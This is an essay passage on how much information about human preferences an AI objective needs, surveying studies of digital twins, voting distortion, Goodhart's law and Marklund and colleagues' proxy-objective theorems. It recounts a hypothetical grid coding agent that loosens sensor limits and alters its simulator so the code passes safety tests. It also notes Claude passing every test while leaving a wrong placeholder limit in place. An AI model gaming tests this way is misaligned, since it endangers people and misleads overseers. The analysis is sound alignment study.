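A short message can correct a system's behaviour if the system understands it. When Claude began writing long comments to defend temporary workarounds, Sumner added a rule of about 100 characters saying that code which needs a paragraph of justification is wrong and must be fixed. He reports that the behaviour stopped within hours.

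Bun passed every test on six platforms before Sumner merged the new code. Sumner claims that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now runs on the Rust version, and Willison (2026) found an unreleased version number in his own copy that supports this. The translation still introduced 19 known errors, mostly where the same code behaves differently in the two languages. In one case, a placeholder Claude had put in the Rust code reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The old code contained the right number, but no test reached the limit, so Claude could pass every test without restoring it.

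A project without an earlier version has neither the 16 million bits of code nor a complete set of tests, so people would have to decide what the program should do or leave Claude to guess.

### The same message with a different model

Some of these experiments compared the effect of the same input on different models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same methods on Olmo3-7B before and after pretraining. Their best score on the maths problems was 1.1% with random parameters and 67.6% with pretrained ones. Kundu and colleagues gave the same nine questions to scoring models of different sizes, and the questions worked well only with the largest, which had 175 billion parameters.

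Later training further shortens the message needed to steer a model. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score. After its developers trained it to follow instructions and solve problems, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. That training had already built human input into the model, including practice problems for the same test, which may account for part of the improvement.

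Finding a short message can also take a lot of data and computation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted the length of the finished program, but not what they used to produce it. They could tell a good program from a bad one because every maths problem had a known answer. Sumner had his tests, and the person who taught the robot could see whether it had landed on its foot. Someone looking for an equally short message about what people value needs a way to score the candidates, and people would have to supply the answers used for scoring.

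## How many bits describe one person or a whole population

People would give different answers, so a message about what people value has to specify whose values it describes. If a system already has a description of what people have in common, a person only has to add how they differ from the rest. Researchers have tested how long that addition must be by giving models different amounts of information about someone and checking how well they predict that person's answers.

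### Two hours of conversation

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer ask 1,052 American adults about their life stories and their views on society. The interviews lasted about two hours each, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants also took the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality test and five games played for real money. The researchers then gave a language model some of the material on one person, withheld the answers they wanted it to predict, and told it to reply as that person would. Their current results come from Claude Opus 5.5. The sizes in the table are rough estimates, which assume one bit per character for the interviews.

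| Information about the person | Approximate size | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common answer) | 0 bits | 59.3% |
| Age, race, education and similar attributes | 15 bits | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 7,000 bits | 67.1% |
| The whole interview | 36,000 bits | 69.4% |
| The interview and answers to other survey questions | 36,000 bits | 72.8% |

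Random guessing gets 35% of answers right, and predicting the most common answer adds 24 points. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, about 20 points more than the most common answer gets right. The fullest description closes two thirds of that gap. The first fifth of the interview adds 7.8 points and the other four fifths add 2.3.

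The much shorter survey answers alone did as well as the whole interview, at 69.3%. With about three options per question, 150 answers hold about 240 bits, and 44 personality ratings on a five-point scale add about 100. A few hundred bits can therefore give a model as much information about someone's attitudes as two hours of talk, if the questions are well chosen. Park and colleagues suggest that surveys predict attitudes well because they are so similar to what is being predicted.

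Giving the model more information about each person did not improve its predictions of how they would play the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.27 with demographic attributes and by 0.29 with the interview and the survey. Guessing the average choice every time was off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so there was some consistency to predict.

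A model could also score above 79.5%. Suppose every question had two options and each person gave his usual answer 88% of the time, lapsing at random otherwise. His two sets of answers would match about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a model that always predicted his usual answer would be right 88% of the time.

### Value profiles

A short description of someone's values in plain words may predict their ratings nearly as well as a long record of their answers. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's ratings, on matters such as hate speech or political opinion, and write a paragraph about the values behind them. They trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from that paragraph. They measured the usable information in a description by how much it improved these predictions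 compared with having no description. This measure is close to mutual information, but it includes only the information a particular model can extract.

On the four larger datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings. Demographic facts added little, except on political questions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor. One line in a profile can change the model's prediction a great deal. When asked whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the model gave "immoral" a 94% chance for someone who ranks the collective good above individual needs, and "moral" a 92% chance for a strong believer in individual liberty.

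Sorensen and colleagues also sorted the raters into a few groups and gave each group one profile. Two groups kept 60% of the usable information on ratings of toxic language and 51% on American political opinions. On both, eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each rater. Naming one of eight groups takes three bits, though the receiver must already have the eight profiles.

Eight groups worked much less well on hate speech and on a collection of moral judgements. The moral collection is weak evidence about people either way, because each "rater" in it is a single value, right or duty. The hate-speech result is more informative. The descriptions there listed many specific likes and dislikes, such as tolerance for profanity or discomfort with stereotypes, and people seem to combine these in too many ways for eight paragraphs to cover.

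### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is a language model instructed to answer as one particular person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies. These studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. A twin's score was 1 minus the gap between its answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that was one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.833.

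Random answers scored 0.629. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, one with 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the full twin scored 0.748. The twins were better at ranking people against one another, with an average correlation of 0.20 between twins and people, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence. A summary a tenth as long as the full record did about as well as the full record.

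A low average error can therefore hide a failure to tell people apart, as *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also found when it tested models on personality questionnaires. The twins in the Peng study varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they imitated. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites another analysis in which twins given up to 500 of a person's answers were easier to predict from a few profile facts than the person was.

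Some of this weakness comes from the older models that Peng and colleagues mainly used. With Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations that Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, which reverses the earlier pattern. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) also reports modest gains over the raw transcript from sorting a person's answers into background, ways of deciding, and priorities. But Peng and colleagues tried several newer models too, and their best correlation with any setup was 0.23. Their questions were further from the material in the record than those in the Park study, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies.

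*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) suggests what the twins miss by looking only at how far each person's answer departs from the average answer to that question. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of this personal signal, while a twin running on a small GPT-4.1 model, which had not seen those answers, recovered 10%. Much of what is stable and distinctive about a person therefore seems to be specific to particular questions and missing from a general description. A person can convey this information only by answering more questions.

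### Whether people differ in only a few ways

If people differed along a handful of dimensions, a short message could still describe most of the variation. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of choices varies most. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the first component in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* follows the majority's preference, while others capture distinct attributes. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) started from 18,319 choices between replies, used GPT-4o to suggest reasons for each choice, and condensed the resulting 4,469 preferences to 21. Placing a person on one of four levels for each of the 21 would take 42 bits.

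That figure leaves out whatever the 21 preferences don't explain, and the studies don't establish how much that is. The researchers who split preferences into thousands of components did not check each one, and could not say whether the last hundred reflected noise or subtle tastes. *From Weights to Words* (2026) finds that small sets of named dimensions capture a large share of the variation that an equal number of principal components would capture, but those components capture only part of the total. The studies also cover only particular kinds of choice, and people who agree about which chatbot reply is better may disagree about how to raise children.

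Models may also make people look simpler than they are. Among the real participants in the Park study, the first principal component explained 14% of the variation in survey answers. Among simulations built from demographics, it explained 43%, and using interviews and surveys lowered that only to 24%. So if an AI system writes the list of dimensions, the length of the list depends partly on the AI system, not just on how much people differ.

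### Three bits every four years

Groups have usually dealt with these differences by voting. A vote for one of eight candidates holds at most three bits, and fewer if the vote is predictable. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now its cyber ambassador, points out that the voter then waits four years to send any more. Ranking all eight candidates would take 15.3 bits. Ten million voters together send up to 30 million bits, but the published totals for eight candidates take only about 150 bits to write down, and naming the winner takes three.

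Economists and computer scientists use distortion to measure what voters lose by sending so little information. They assume that each voter gives every option a value, and they call the option with the highest total the best. Distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total to the winner's, given the ballots.

Suppose 100 residents choose between a pool, a library and a park, and each has 100 points to spread over the three. Fifty-one give the pool 34 points and the library and park 33 each. The other 49 give all their points to the library. If everyone votes for their favorite, the pool wins by 51 to 49. But the pool has 1,734 points in total, about a quarter of the library's 6,583, so the distortion of the voting rule is at least about 3.8.

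Now suppose each voter also says whether he gives more than half of his points to his favourite. The 49 library voters say yes and the 51 pool voters say no. From the ballots alone, the organisers can tell that the library has more than 2,450 points, but they can be sure of only about 1,700 for the pool. A rule that picks the option with the highest guaranteed total therefore chooses the library. The extra question doubles the number of possible ballots from three to six, so each ballot holds 2.6 bits. Ranking the three options also allows six possible ballots, but it would not have helped, because a ranking doesn't show how strongly people feel. The pool would still come first for 51 people and could come second for everyone else.

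More generally, with m options, the winner of an ordinary vote has at least 1/m of the votes, and each of those voters gives it at least 1/m of their points. It therefore has at least 1/m² of all the points, so the distortion is at most m². According to *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022), no rule that picks its winner without using chance can guarantee a distortion below the order of m², even when it uses voters' full rankings. A rule that uses chance can achieve a distortion of about the square root of m.

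*Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, 2020) gives the number of bits each voter must send if the organisers can design the questions freely. According to the summary in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a distortion of d with m options takes about m/d bits per voter when the questions are fixed and about m/d³ when the organisers may choose them at random, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 options, a distortion of 10 takes about 100 bits per voter with fixed questions and about one with random questions. A distortion of 2 takes about 500 bits with fixed questions and 125 with random ones.

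So a few bits per person can be enough if the organisers ask the right questions and accept a rough result. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) explains that the bounds assume voters' values are normalised, which here means that everyone has the same number of points. If each spends every point on one option, a resident who would lose her home counts the same as one who would lose a parking space, and this kind of ballot doesn't collect the information needed to weight them differently.

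By the sampling formula used earlier for juries, about 450 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average rating of each of eight options to within 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence, however large the population is. If each rating holds three bits, they send about 10,800 bits. Simulating the population is a poor substitute. Across the 164 outcomes in the twin study, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying about ten people.

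### When the options multiply

These counts all assume a list of separate options. If people want to divide up a set of things, the value of one thing may depend on what comes with it, as a left shoe is worth little without the right one. Each combination then has to count as its own option, and the number of combinations grows very fast as the set gets larger.

*The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proved that some problems of this type need an exponential number of bits. For example, two companies might be dividing an even number of radio licences. Each company values any bundle of fewer than half the licences at 0 and any bundle of more than half at 1. It may value each bundle of exactly half at either 0 or 1, and only that company knows which. With 4 licences there are 6 bundles of exactly half, with 20 there are 184,756,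 and with 40 there are about 138 billion.

For every set of values the first company might have, there is an opposite set for the second such that every division is worth exactly 1 in total. Suppose two of these matched pairs swap their second companies. At least one of the new pairs has a division worth 2, but any division worth 2 to that pair is worth 0 to the other, which could have had at least 1. If a procedure produced the same messages for both original pairs, it would also produce them for both new pairs, and would have to give all four the same division. That division would be wrong for at least one of the new pairs. The procedure therefore needs a different sequence of messages for every possible set of values, so the companies must exchange at least one bit per bundle.

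Nisan and Segal also showed that approximation doesn't solve the problem in general. Selling all the licences together to the higher bidder secures at least half of the best possible value, but guaranteeing any fixed share above half still takes exponentially many bits. This is a worst-case result. If each licence had its own value regardless of the others, a company could report 20 values at ten bits each, or 200 bits. A short message is enough to divide things up when the receiver already knows which combinations matter, and people's wishes about a whole society surely involve a great many combinations.

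### Wider channels and better listeners

Tang wants people to send much more information. In a June 2026 interview, which Graham transcribed in *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine*, Tang says that the problems governments face need "much higher resolution" than a vote every four years, and proposes "broad listening", in which AI tools help large numbers of people hear one another. Elsewhere Tang compares elections to a connection with a fast download and almost no upload. Tang told the AI Now Institute that people should ask how AI can increase "the bandwidth of human listening and agency".

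Tang's main example is Taiwan's response to deepfake advertisements. The government sent 200,000 text messages asking people what to do about the scams. Thousands volunteered, and a lottery picked 447 of them to mirror the population. They proposed that advertisers digitally sign their advertisements and that platforms pay the victims of unsigned ones. More than 85% agreed, and Tang says these scams fell by over 94% in 2025 after the proposals became law.

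The figure comes from Tang, who helped run the process, and the drop was probably due mostly to the new liability, which any legislature could have imposed. The assembly also drew on volunteers, so it was not a random sample of the public. But unlike voters in a ballot, the participants wrote the options as well as choosing among them.

Buterin also wants richer input but puts more weight on the AI that interprets it. According to ForkLog, he thinks language models ease the limits of human attention and greatly scale human judgement. A few careful answers can then govern many decisions, as in distilled human judgement. *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) describes an "LLM shadow" of each member of a group. The shadow would examine confidential information that the organisation could never show to thousands of people, and cryptography would ensure that only its decision came out.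 The decision might be a single bit, but it would depend on all the information the shadow had about the member and the case. Buterin also wants tools that let people keep correcting an AI system while it works, so that they give their input over time.

The studies of individuals support part of this, since a few hundred bits of survey answers brought a model much closer to a person's attitudes. But a shadow has to decide about something new, which is where the twins did worst. Shadows that all ran on the same model would also share its leanings, and adding more shadows would not correct that bias, just as adding jurors does not correct a bias they share. In the same talk, Buterin worries that a few similar models will pull the whole world in one direction.

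### Answers that people make up as they go

All of these counts assume that people have preferences before anyone asks. Marklund and colleagues' lower bound on message length, for instance, starts from true preferences that the message encodes. Psychologists have long doubted that such preferences always exist. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet, then put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing draws attention to the odds and pricing draws attention to the money, so each question produces its own ranking rather than an inaccurate report of a single one.

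When the way a question is asked affects the answer, whoever writes it supplies some of the bits. An organiser who wanted the riskier of two bets to win could ask people to price the bets instead of choosing between them, and the records would show only the public's answers. Longer questionnaires do not solve this, because the wording of each added question can also affect the answer.

The objection is weaker on subjects that people know well, where they have fairly stable answers to communicate. People's scores on the personality test correlated at 0.95 with their scores two weeks later, and in the twin data, their earlier answers recovered more than half of what was distinctive about them. The fifth of survey answers that changed in two weeks is harder to interpret because it includes slips, real changes of mind, and answers that people made up on the spot.

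People can also improve their preferences by looking at them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people read and edit the value profile that a model infers from their ratings. A person might find that the profile fits her ratings but not the person she wants to be, and change it. Her edit adds information that nobody could have extracted from the ratings. Similarly, few of the 447 people in Taiwan probably had a view on a platform's liability for unsigned advertisements before they discussed it, so a record of their opinions from the week before would have held little on the subject, however many bits it contained.

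## What happens when a short objective is optimised hard

An incomplete message about what people want may do little harm if the system receiving it considers only a few plans. The harm can grow with optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how widely a system searches for a high score. A system that chooses the better of two plans will rarely come across one that scores well only because of a gap in its objective, but a system that searches billions of plans will probably find such a plan if it exists.

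People call this effect Goodhart's law, which Marklund and colleagues state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". To see when the measure fails, suppose the true values of a system's possible plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The objective scores each plan at its true value plus a random error of the same typical size. One plan in 10,000 is worth 0 but scores 100 because of a loophole. The system draws some plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

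| Plans the system considers | Chance that a loophole plan is among them | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Searching more plans helps up to about 1,000, even though half of the variation in ordinary scores is error. Beyond that, the result depends increasingly on whether the search finds the loophole. If the loophole plan were worth −10 instead of 0, the average value of the chosen plan would be 1.12 at 1,000 plans and −5.3 at 10,000. A designer who tested the objective on 100 plans at a time would see the loophole in about one trial in 100, and could easily conclude that the objective worked.

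### Attributes that the objective leaves out

An objective can also go wrong by leaving out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person whose utility depends on L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only J < L of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.

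They prove that if the robot keeps raising its score until the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above that level, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because users' attention is limited. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. For a numerical illustration, suppose that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system shifts resources evenly.

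| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The site improves at first and then gets worse. Raising the score by the last 1% lowers true utility by about 12%. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers put in the objective.

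They also prove when the loss has no limit, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, this happens when people cannot indefinitely accept less of one attribute in return for more of another. By contrast, if one extra unit of revenue always made up for one lost unit of well-being, and the website could always trade them at that rate, the system could reduce well-being indefinitely and leave people no worse off. Few people would accept that exchange without limit, so the condition for unlimited loss seems realistic for the things they care about most.

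In this example, designers leave out community well-being because it is extremely hard to measure. The length of the message has little to do with the omission, since the words "community well-being" take about 20 bits. A language model could now estimate well-being from what users write, but the system would then search for whatever raised the model's estimate.

### How Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe

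Marklund and colleagues measure the designer's input in bits, rather than in attributes as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do. In their model, the designer's message about the true preferences r\* determines the proxy r̂ before the agent learns anything about its environment. Both r\* and r̂ assign a number to each outcome, and an outcome is a whole history, such as every prompt, log and test result that a coding agent will ever see. The agent then learns how its environment works and carries out the plan with the highest expected score under r̂.

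Marklund and colleagues call this kind of objective consequentialist because it scores only results. They contrast it with a deontological objective, which scores actions, as when developers train a system to imitate people. A consequentialist objective can reward a system for curing cancer even if nobody knows how to do it, but it leaves the choice of method to the system.

To define catastrophe, they compare two robots. One runs an untrained neural network, falls over and lies there, doing no good and no harm. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average result anyone could get without information about the world or the designer's wishes. They think of V₀ as the designer's starting point before deploying any AI. The other robot is superintelligent and maximises a random function of what its cameras see, so it would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images. The primordial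 value, V̄, is the best average result of pursuing an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. It is close to zero in the cases they have in mind.

The safety threshold V† lies between these two values, and any average performance below it counts as catastrophic. The term therefore covers more than human extinction. Any result below the threshold is worse for people than a system that achieves nothing, but a result only slightly worse than that may still be above the threshold.

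They illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The company scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits. It then alters the simulator so the code still passes. Both changes raise its score and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. An incompetent agent would struggle to get even one change accepted.

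### The lower bound in Theorem 1

Theorem 1 gives the least information about the true preferences that the proxy must contain for the agent's average performance to reach the threshold:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D / p

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the worlds the agent might turn out to be in. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the threshold and a baseline b, a measure in bits of how far apart the two are:

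D = V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))

In general, b is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the results that an unrelated objective produces. The formula is simpler when every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, an unrelated objective gets an average reward of 0.001, and b can be 0.001.

With a threshold of 0.5, D is 4.48 − 0.50, or about 4 bits. Identifying a safe outcome every time would take about 10 bits, because one in 1,000 outcomes is safe. D is lower because a threshold of 0.5 lets the agent fail half the time. Most people would want a higher threshold for a dangerous system, so the table also gives the bound for 0.99.

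| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum bits, threshold 0.5 | Minimum bits, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40 | 98 |
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 980 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | 98,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 million | 9.8 million |

At the lower threshold, 300 bits are too few once no outcome has an attainability above about 1 in 75. The rarity of safe outcomes matters much less. If one outcome in a million were safe instead of one in 1,000, D would rise only from 4 bits to 9.

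Low attainability raises the total number of bits because the designer has to allow for good outcomes that turn out to be out of reach. Marklund and colleagues explain this with a toy problem. Suppose attainability is 1 in 100, and each outcome has a random label from 1 to 100. When the agent starts work, it finds that it can reach only the outcomes with one label. The designer did not know which label that would be, so the outcome that the proxy ranks highest for each label has to be safe often enough. Each of these choices takes about 4 bits to get right, and knowing one doesn't help with the others, so the total is about 400 bits. The objective therefore has to include more backup plans when the world is harder to predict.

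The theorem gives only a minimum length for the objective. If the bound is 200 bits, a 300-bit objective might be safe, or it might be too short by a factor of a million. Under the theorem's premises, a bound of 4 million bits rules out a 300-bit objective, but no value of the bound can show that an objective is long enough. Because p refers to the single most attainable outcome, one easily reached outcome lowers the bound even if every other outcome remains as hard to reach as before.

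Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. Specifying one complete history might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. This estimate seems too high for D, the quantity in their theorem, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to write down. For D to reach a terabyte (8 trillion bits), fewer than one history in 2 to the power of 8 trillion would have to be safe. That is conceivable if the count includes every possible string of characters, since almost all of them are gibberish. But a designer doesn't have to use bits to rule out gibberish if the system already predicts that it won't occur.

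### Independent rewards and fixed objectives

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences plainly have more structure than this. If two futures differ only in the colour of one front door, the assumption implies that learning people would love the first does not make the second any more likely to be good.

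The assumption that rewards are independent also rules out pointers. "Keep people alive" is a useful short message because almost every future in which everyone has died is bad for the same reason. If rewards were independent, no description of a future could predict its value, so the designer would have to pick out safe futures one at a time, as the owner of the Outcome Pump had to do with the rescue.

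Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All the outcomes in a group have the same reward, the agent knows the groups, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula is the same except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues do not expect this to lower the bound much because, they argue, similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none, so the group is no more attainable than any one of its members.

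That step is doubtful for large groups. Nobody could make an electricity grid produce one exact sequence of sensor readings over a year, but a competent operator can almost certainly keep it running normally for that long. The attainability of the whole group of normal years is therefore close to 1, which lowers the bound to about 4 bits. The bound depends on how finely human values divide up the possible futures. If many small details could each ruin a future, the groups would be small and hard to reach, whereas if most details don't matter, a few groups would contain most of what the agent could achieve. Marklund and colleagues say that their version of generalisation is unlikely ever to hold exactly, and they leave other versions to future work.

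Marklund and colleagues also assume that the outcomes an agent can achieve contain no clues about what the designer wants. In reality, an agent that learned about the world would notice hospitals, locks and fire engines, and could infer a good deal from them. In the model, the designer has already fixed the objective, so the agent uses what it knows about hospitals only to raise its score. Marklund and colleagues accept that a fixed objective is not the best arrangement and suggest updating it during use, but they do not prove how much this would help.

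Buterin's two mechanisms fit the model to different degrees. Futarchy scores policies by their measured results, so its objective is consequentialist, though traders can bet only on policies that someone has proposed. In distilled human judgement, the jury scores the answers themselves, so the objective is closer to deontological. It is also unclear how well today's language models fit. Developers usually train them and then deploy them with fixed parameters, and in that state they are not explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues list the safety of such systems as an open question, since some people worry that they might still act as if they were pursuing an objective.

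### Whether training text is part of the message

Four million bits is about 730,000 words of English at one bit per character, or several long novels. A language model is trained on far more text than this before anyone gives it an instruction. Whether Theorem 1 rules out a short instruction therefore depends on whether the training text counts as part of the message.

In the model, the true preferences can influence the proxy only through the message. If developers build the objective from an AI's knowledge of people, the training text is part of the message, because people with preferences wrote it. The bound then applies to the text and the instruction together, so a bound of 4 million bits does not rule out a 300-bit instruction. Training text of 10¹³ tokens, the rough figure for GPT-4, holds perhaps 4 × 10¹³ bits. The larger estimate, for a million histories of a terabyte each, is 8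 × 10¹⁸ bits, about 200,000 times as many, so the text would still be far too little.

The other possibility is to treat the text as background knowledge and count only what the designer adds. The count then starts from a prior that already reflects what the text shows about human preferences. Under that prior, most futures without people are bad, so the rewards of different futures are no longer independent, as Theorem 1 requires. Theorem 2 helps only if human preferences fall into separate groups.

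Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. The inequality between the length of the message and the information in the proxy does hold however developers make the objective, but it does not show that a few hundred bits are too few for a pretrained model. The pretraining text could help only to the extent that the objective draws on it. If the developers trained a scoring model that ignored what the text contained about human life, the theorem would apply to the scoring model, however much the system pursuing its scores had learned from the text.

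### How close an objective has to be

Two objectives that contain the same amount of information about human preferences can leave out very different things. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that any future without a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". His examples, recounted in *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, involve designers who forget one dimension of value, such as boredom or consciousness. A system with no notion of boredom might repeat a single good experience forever, and one with no notion of consciousness might build a rich civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

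Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. He thinks this idea leads people to expect that aligning a superintelligence will require great precision. He notes that the theoretical arguments also apply to differences between human value systems, so if they are sound, a person has reason to fear an extreme optimiser with a neighbour's values as well as one with a machine's.

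The number of bits by which two objectives differ is a poor measure of how much the difference matters. Reversing a goal adds only a few bits to its description but turns the best outcome into the worst. Describing a person's taste in music could take thousands of bits, but getting it wrong would do little harm.

Adding something unwanted to an objective is often less harmful than leaving something out. *On the fragility of values* gives an argument for this. Suppose a system maximises U + W, where U is human values and W is an unrelated goal that can never contribute more than one unit. The system will never give up more than one unit of U for W, so the world will still be good if one unit is a small loss. The paper concludes that values are reasonably robust once someone has fully specified them, but fragile while people are still trying to define them.

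*On the fragility of values* argues in reply that an objective can omit something without destroying it. The modern world does not try to maximise carbon dioxide but still produces a great deal of it. Some human values, perhaps including autonomy, may also be means to other ends, so leaving them out of the ultimate objective would make no difference. This is a fair point about by-products of something the system pursues, but it does not help with attributes that compete for resources, as all of them do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

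*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) examines how narrow the target is. It defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a mostly-great future as one with at least half that value. It compares futures using gambles, so one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the second.

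Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little suffering, and argue that one mistake could still lose most of the achievable value. Its people might own digital minds that deserve rights, ban the most valuable experiences, or stay in one solar system when a galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable. They suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of many factors. Seven factors at 90% each give 48%, just below the mostly-great level, and 200 factors at 80% each give about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A critic objects in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* that factors between zero and one cannot represent a future that is worse than nothing.

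A short message can specify a narrow target. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise about a dozen questions that a future society could get wrong, such as how to weigh happiness against suffering and who may claim other star systems. If each question had four possible answers, answering them all would take about 24 bits. People can't supply those bits now because they disagree about the answers and may not have thought of all the questions.

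An objective might also miss this target while reliably avoiding catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' sense. A future with 40% of the best feasible value could be far better than the present.

### Few bits and limited pressure

Marklund and colleagues' third theorem concerns an agent whose search is limited. It starts from a baseline that chooses at random among the best uninformed plans, and it pays a penalty for moving away from that baseline. If P₀(π) is the baseline's probability of choosing plan π, and f(π) is the plan's expected score on the proxy, the agent chooses the plan with a probability proportional to

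P₀(π) × e^(λ f(π))

λ is the optimisation pressure. When it is zero, the agent follows the baseline. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to choose either of two plans, which score 1 and 0. The agent then picks the higher-scoring plan 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 99.995% of the time at λ = 10.

They prove that, for any number of bits above zero, some proxy carrying at most that many bits lets the agent do better than V₀ if λ is small enough. The only other requirement is that the baseline's plans sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward and a lot of independent noise. Under light pressure, the noise averages out but the faint signal does not, so the first small increase in λ improves the results. They call this Goldilocks' law because the best amount of capability lies between none and too much.

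The guaranteed gain can be tiny. Suppose the true values of the baseline's plans have a variance of 0.25, the proxy keeps a tenth of the true signal, and λ is 0.1. The average then improves by roughly 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.0025, on a scale from −1 to 1. The proof also assumes that errors are unrelated to the designer's preferences. Human designers often make systematic mistakes, such as rewarding whatever is easy to measure, so an agent under light optimisation pressure could still move steadily in the wrong direction.

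A better baseline makes limited pressure much more useful. The mathematics of a small increase in λ works for any starting point. During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a language model for drifting away from its pretrained version, and they may also stop the training early. The pretrained model has already learned a great deal about people from their writing, so a short objective only has to improve on behaviour that is already fairly sensible. Training text can therefore also supply the missing bits through the baseline instead of the objective.

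Bits can also measure optimisation pressure. Picking the best-scoring of N random plans moves a system at most log₂ N bits away from its baseline. In the loophole example, about 10 bits of selection gave the best result, and 13 bits, or 10,000 plans, halved the average value. Using distilled human judgement to choose among 1,000 submissions likewise applies only about 10 bits. But the submitters may have searched much harder before they entered, and a loophole they found can affect the jury's scores.

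Limiting the pressure also limits what a system can achieve, since one that stays close to what it already does will not cure cancer. Limiting a system's options is another way to reduce the risk. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes an approach to building powerful AI systems that relies on control over both their motivations and their options. The loophole example is a reason to control both, because a loophole plan can do no damage if the system cannot carry it out.

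### Systems that already game their scores

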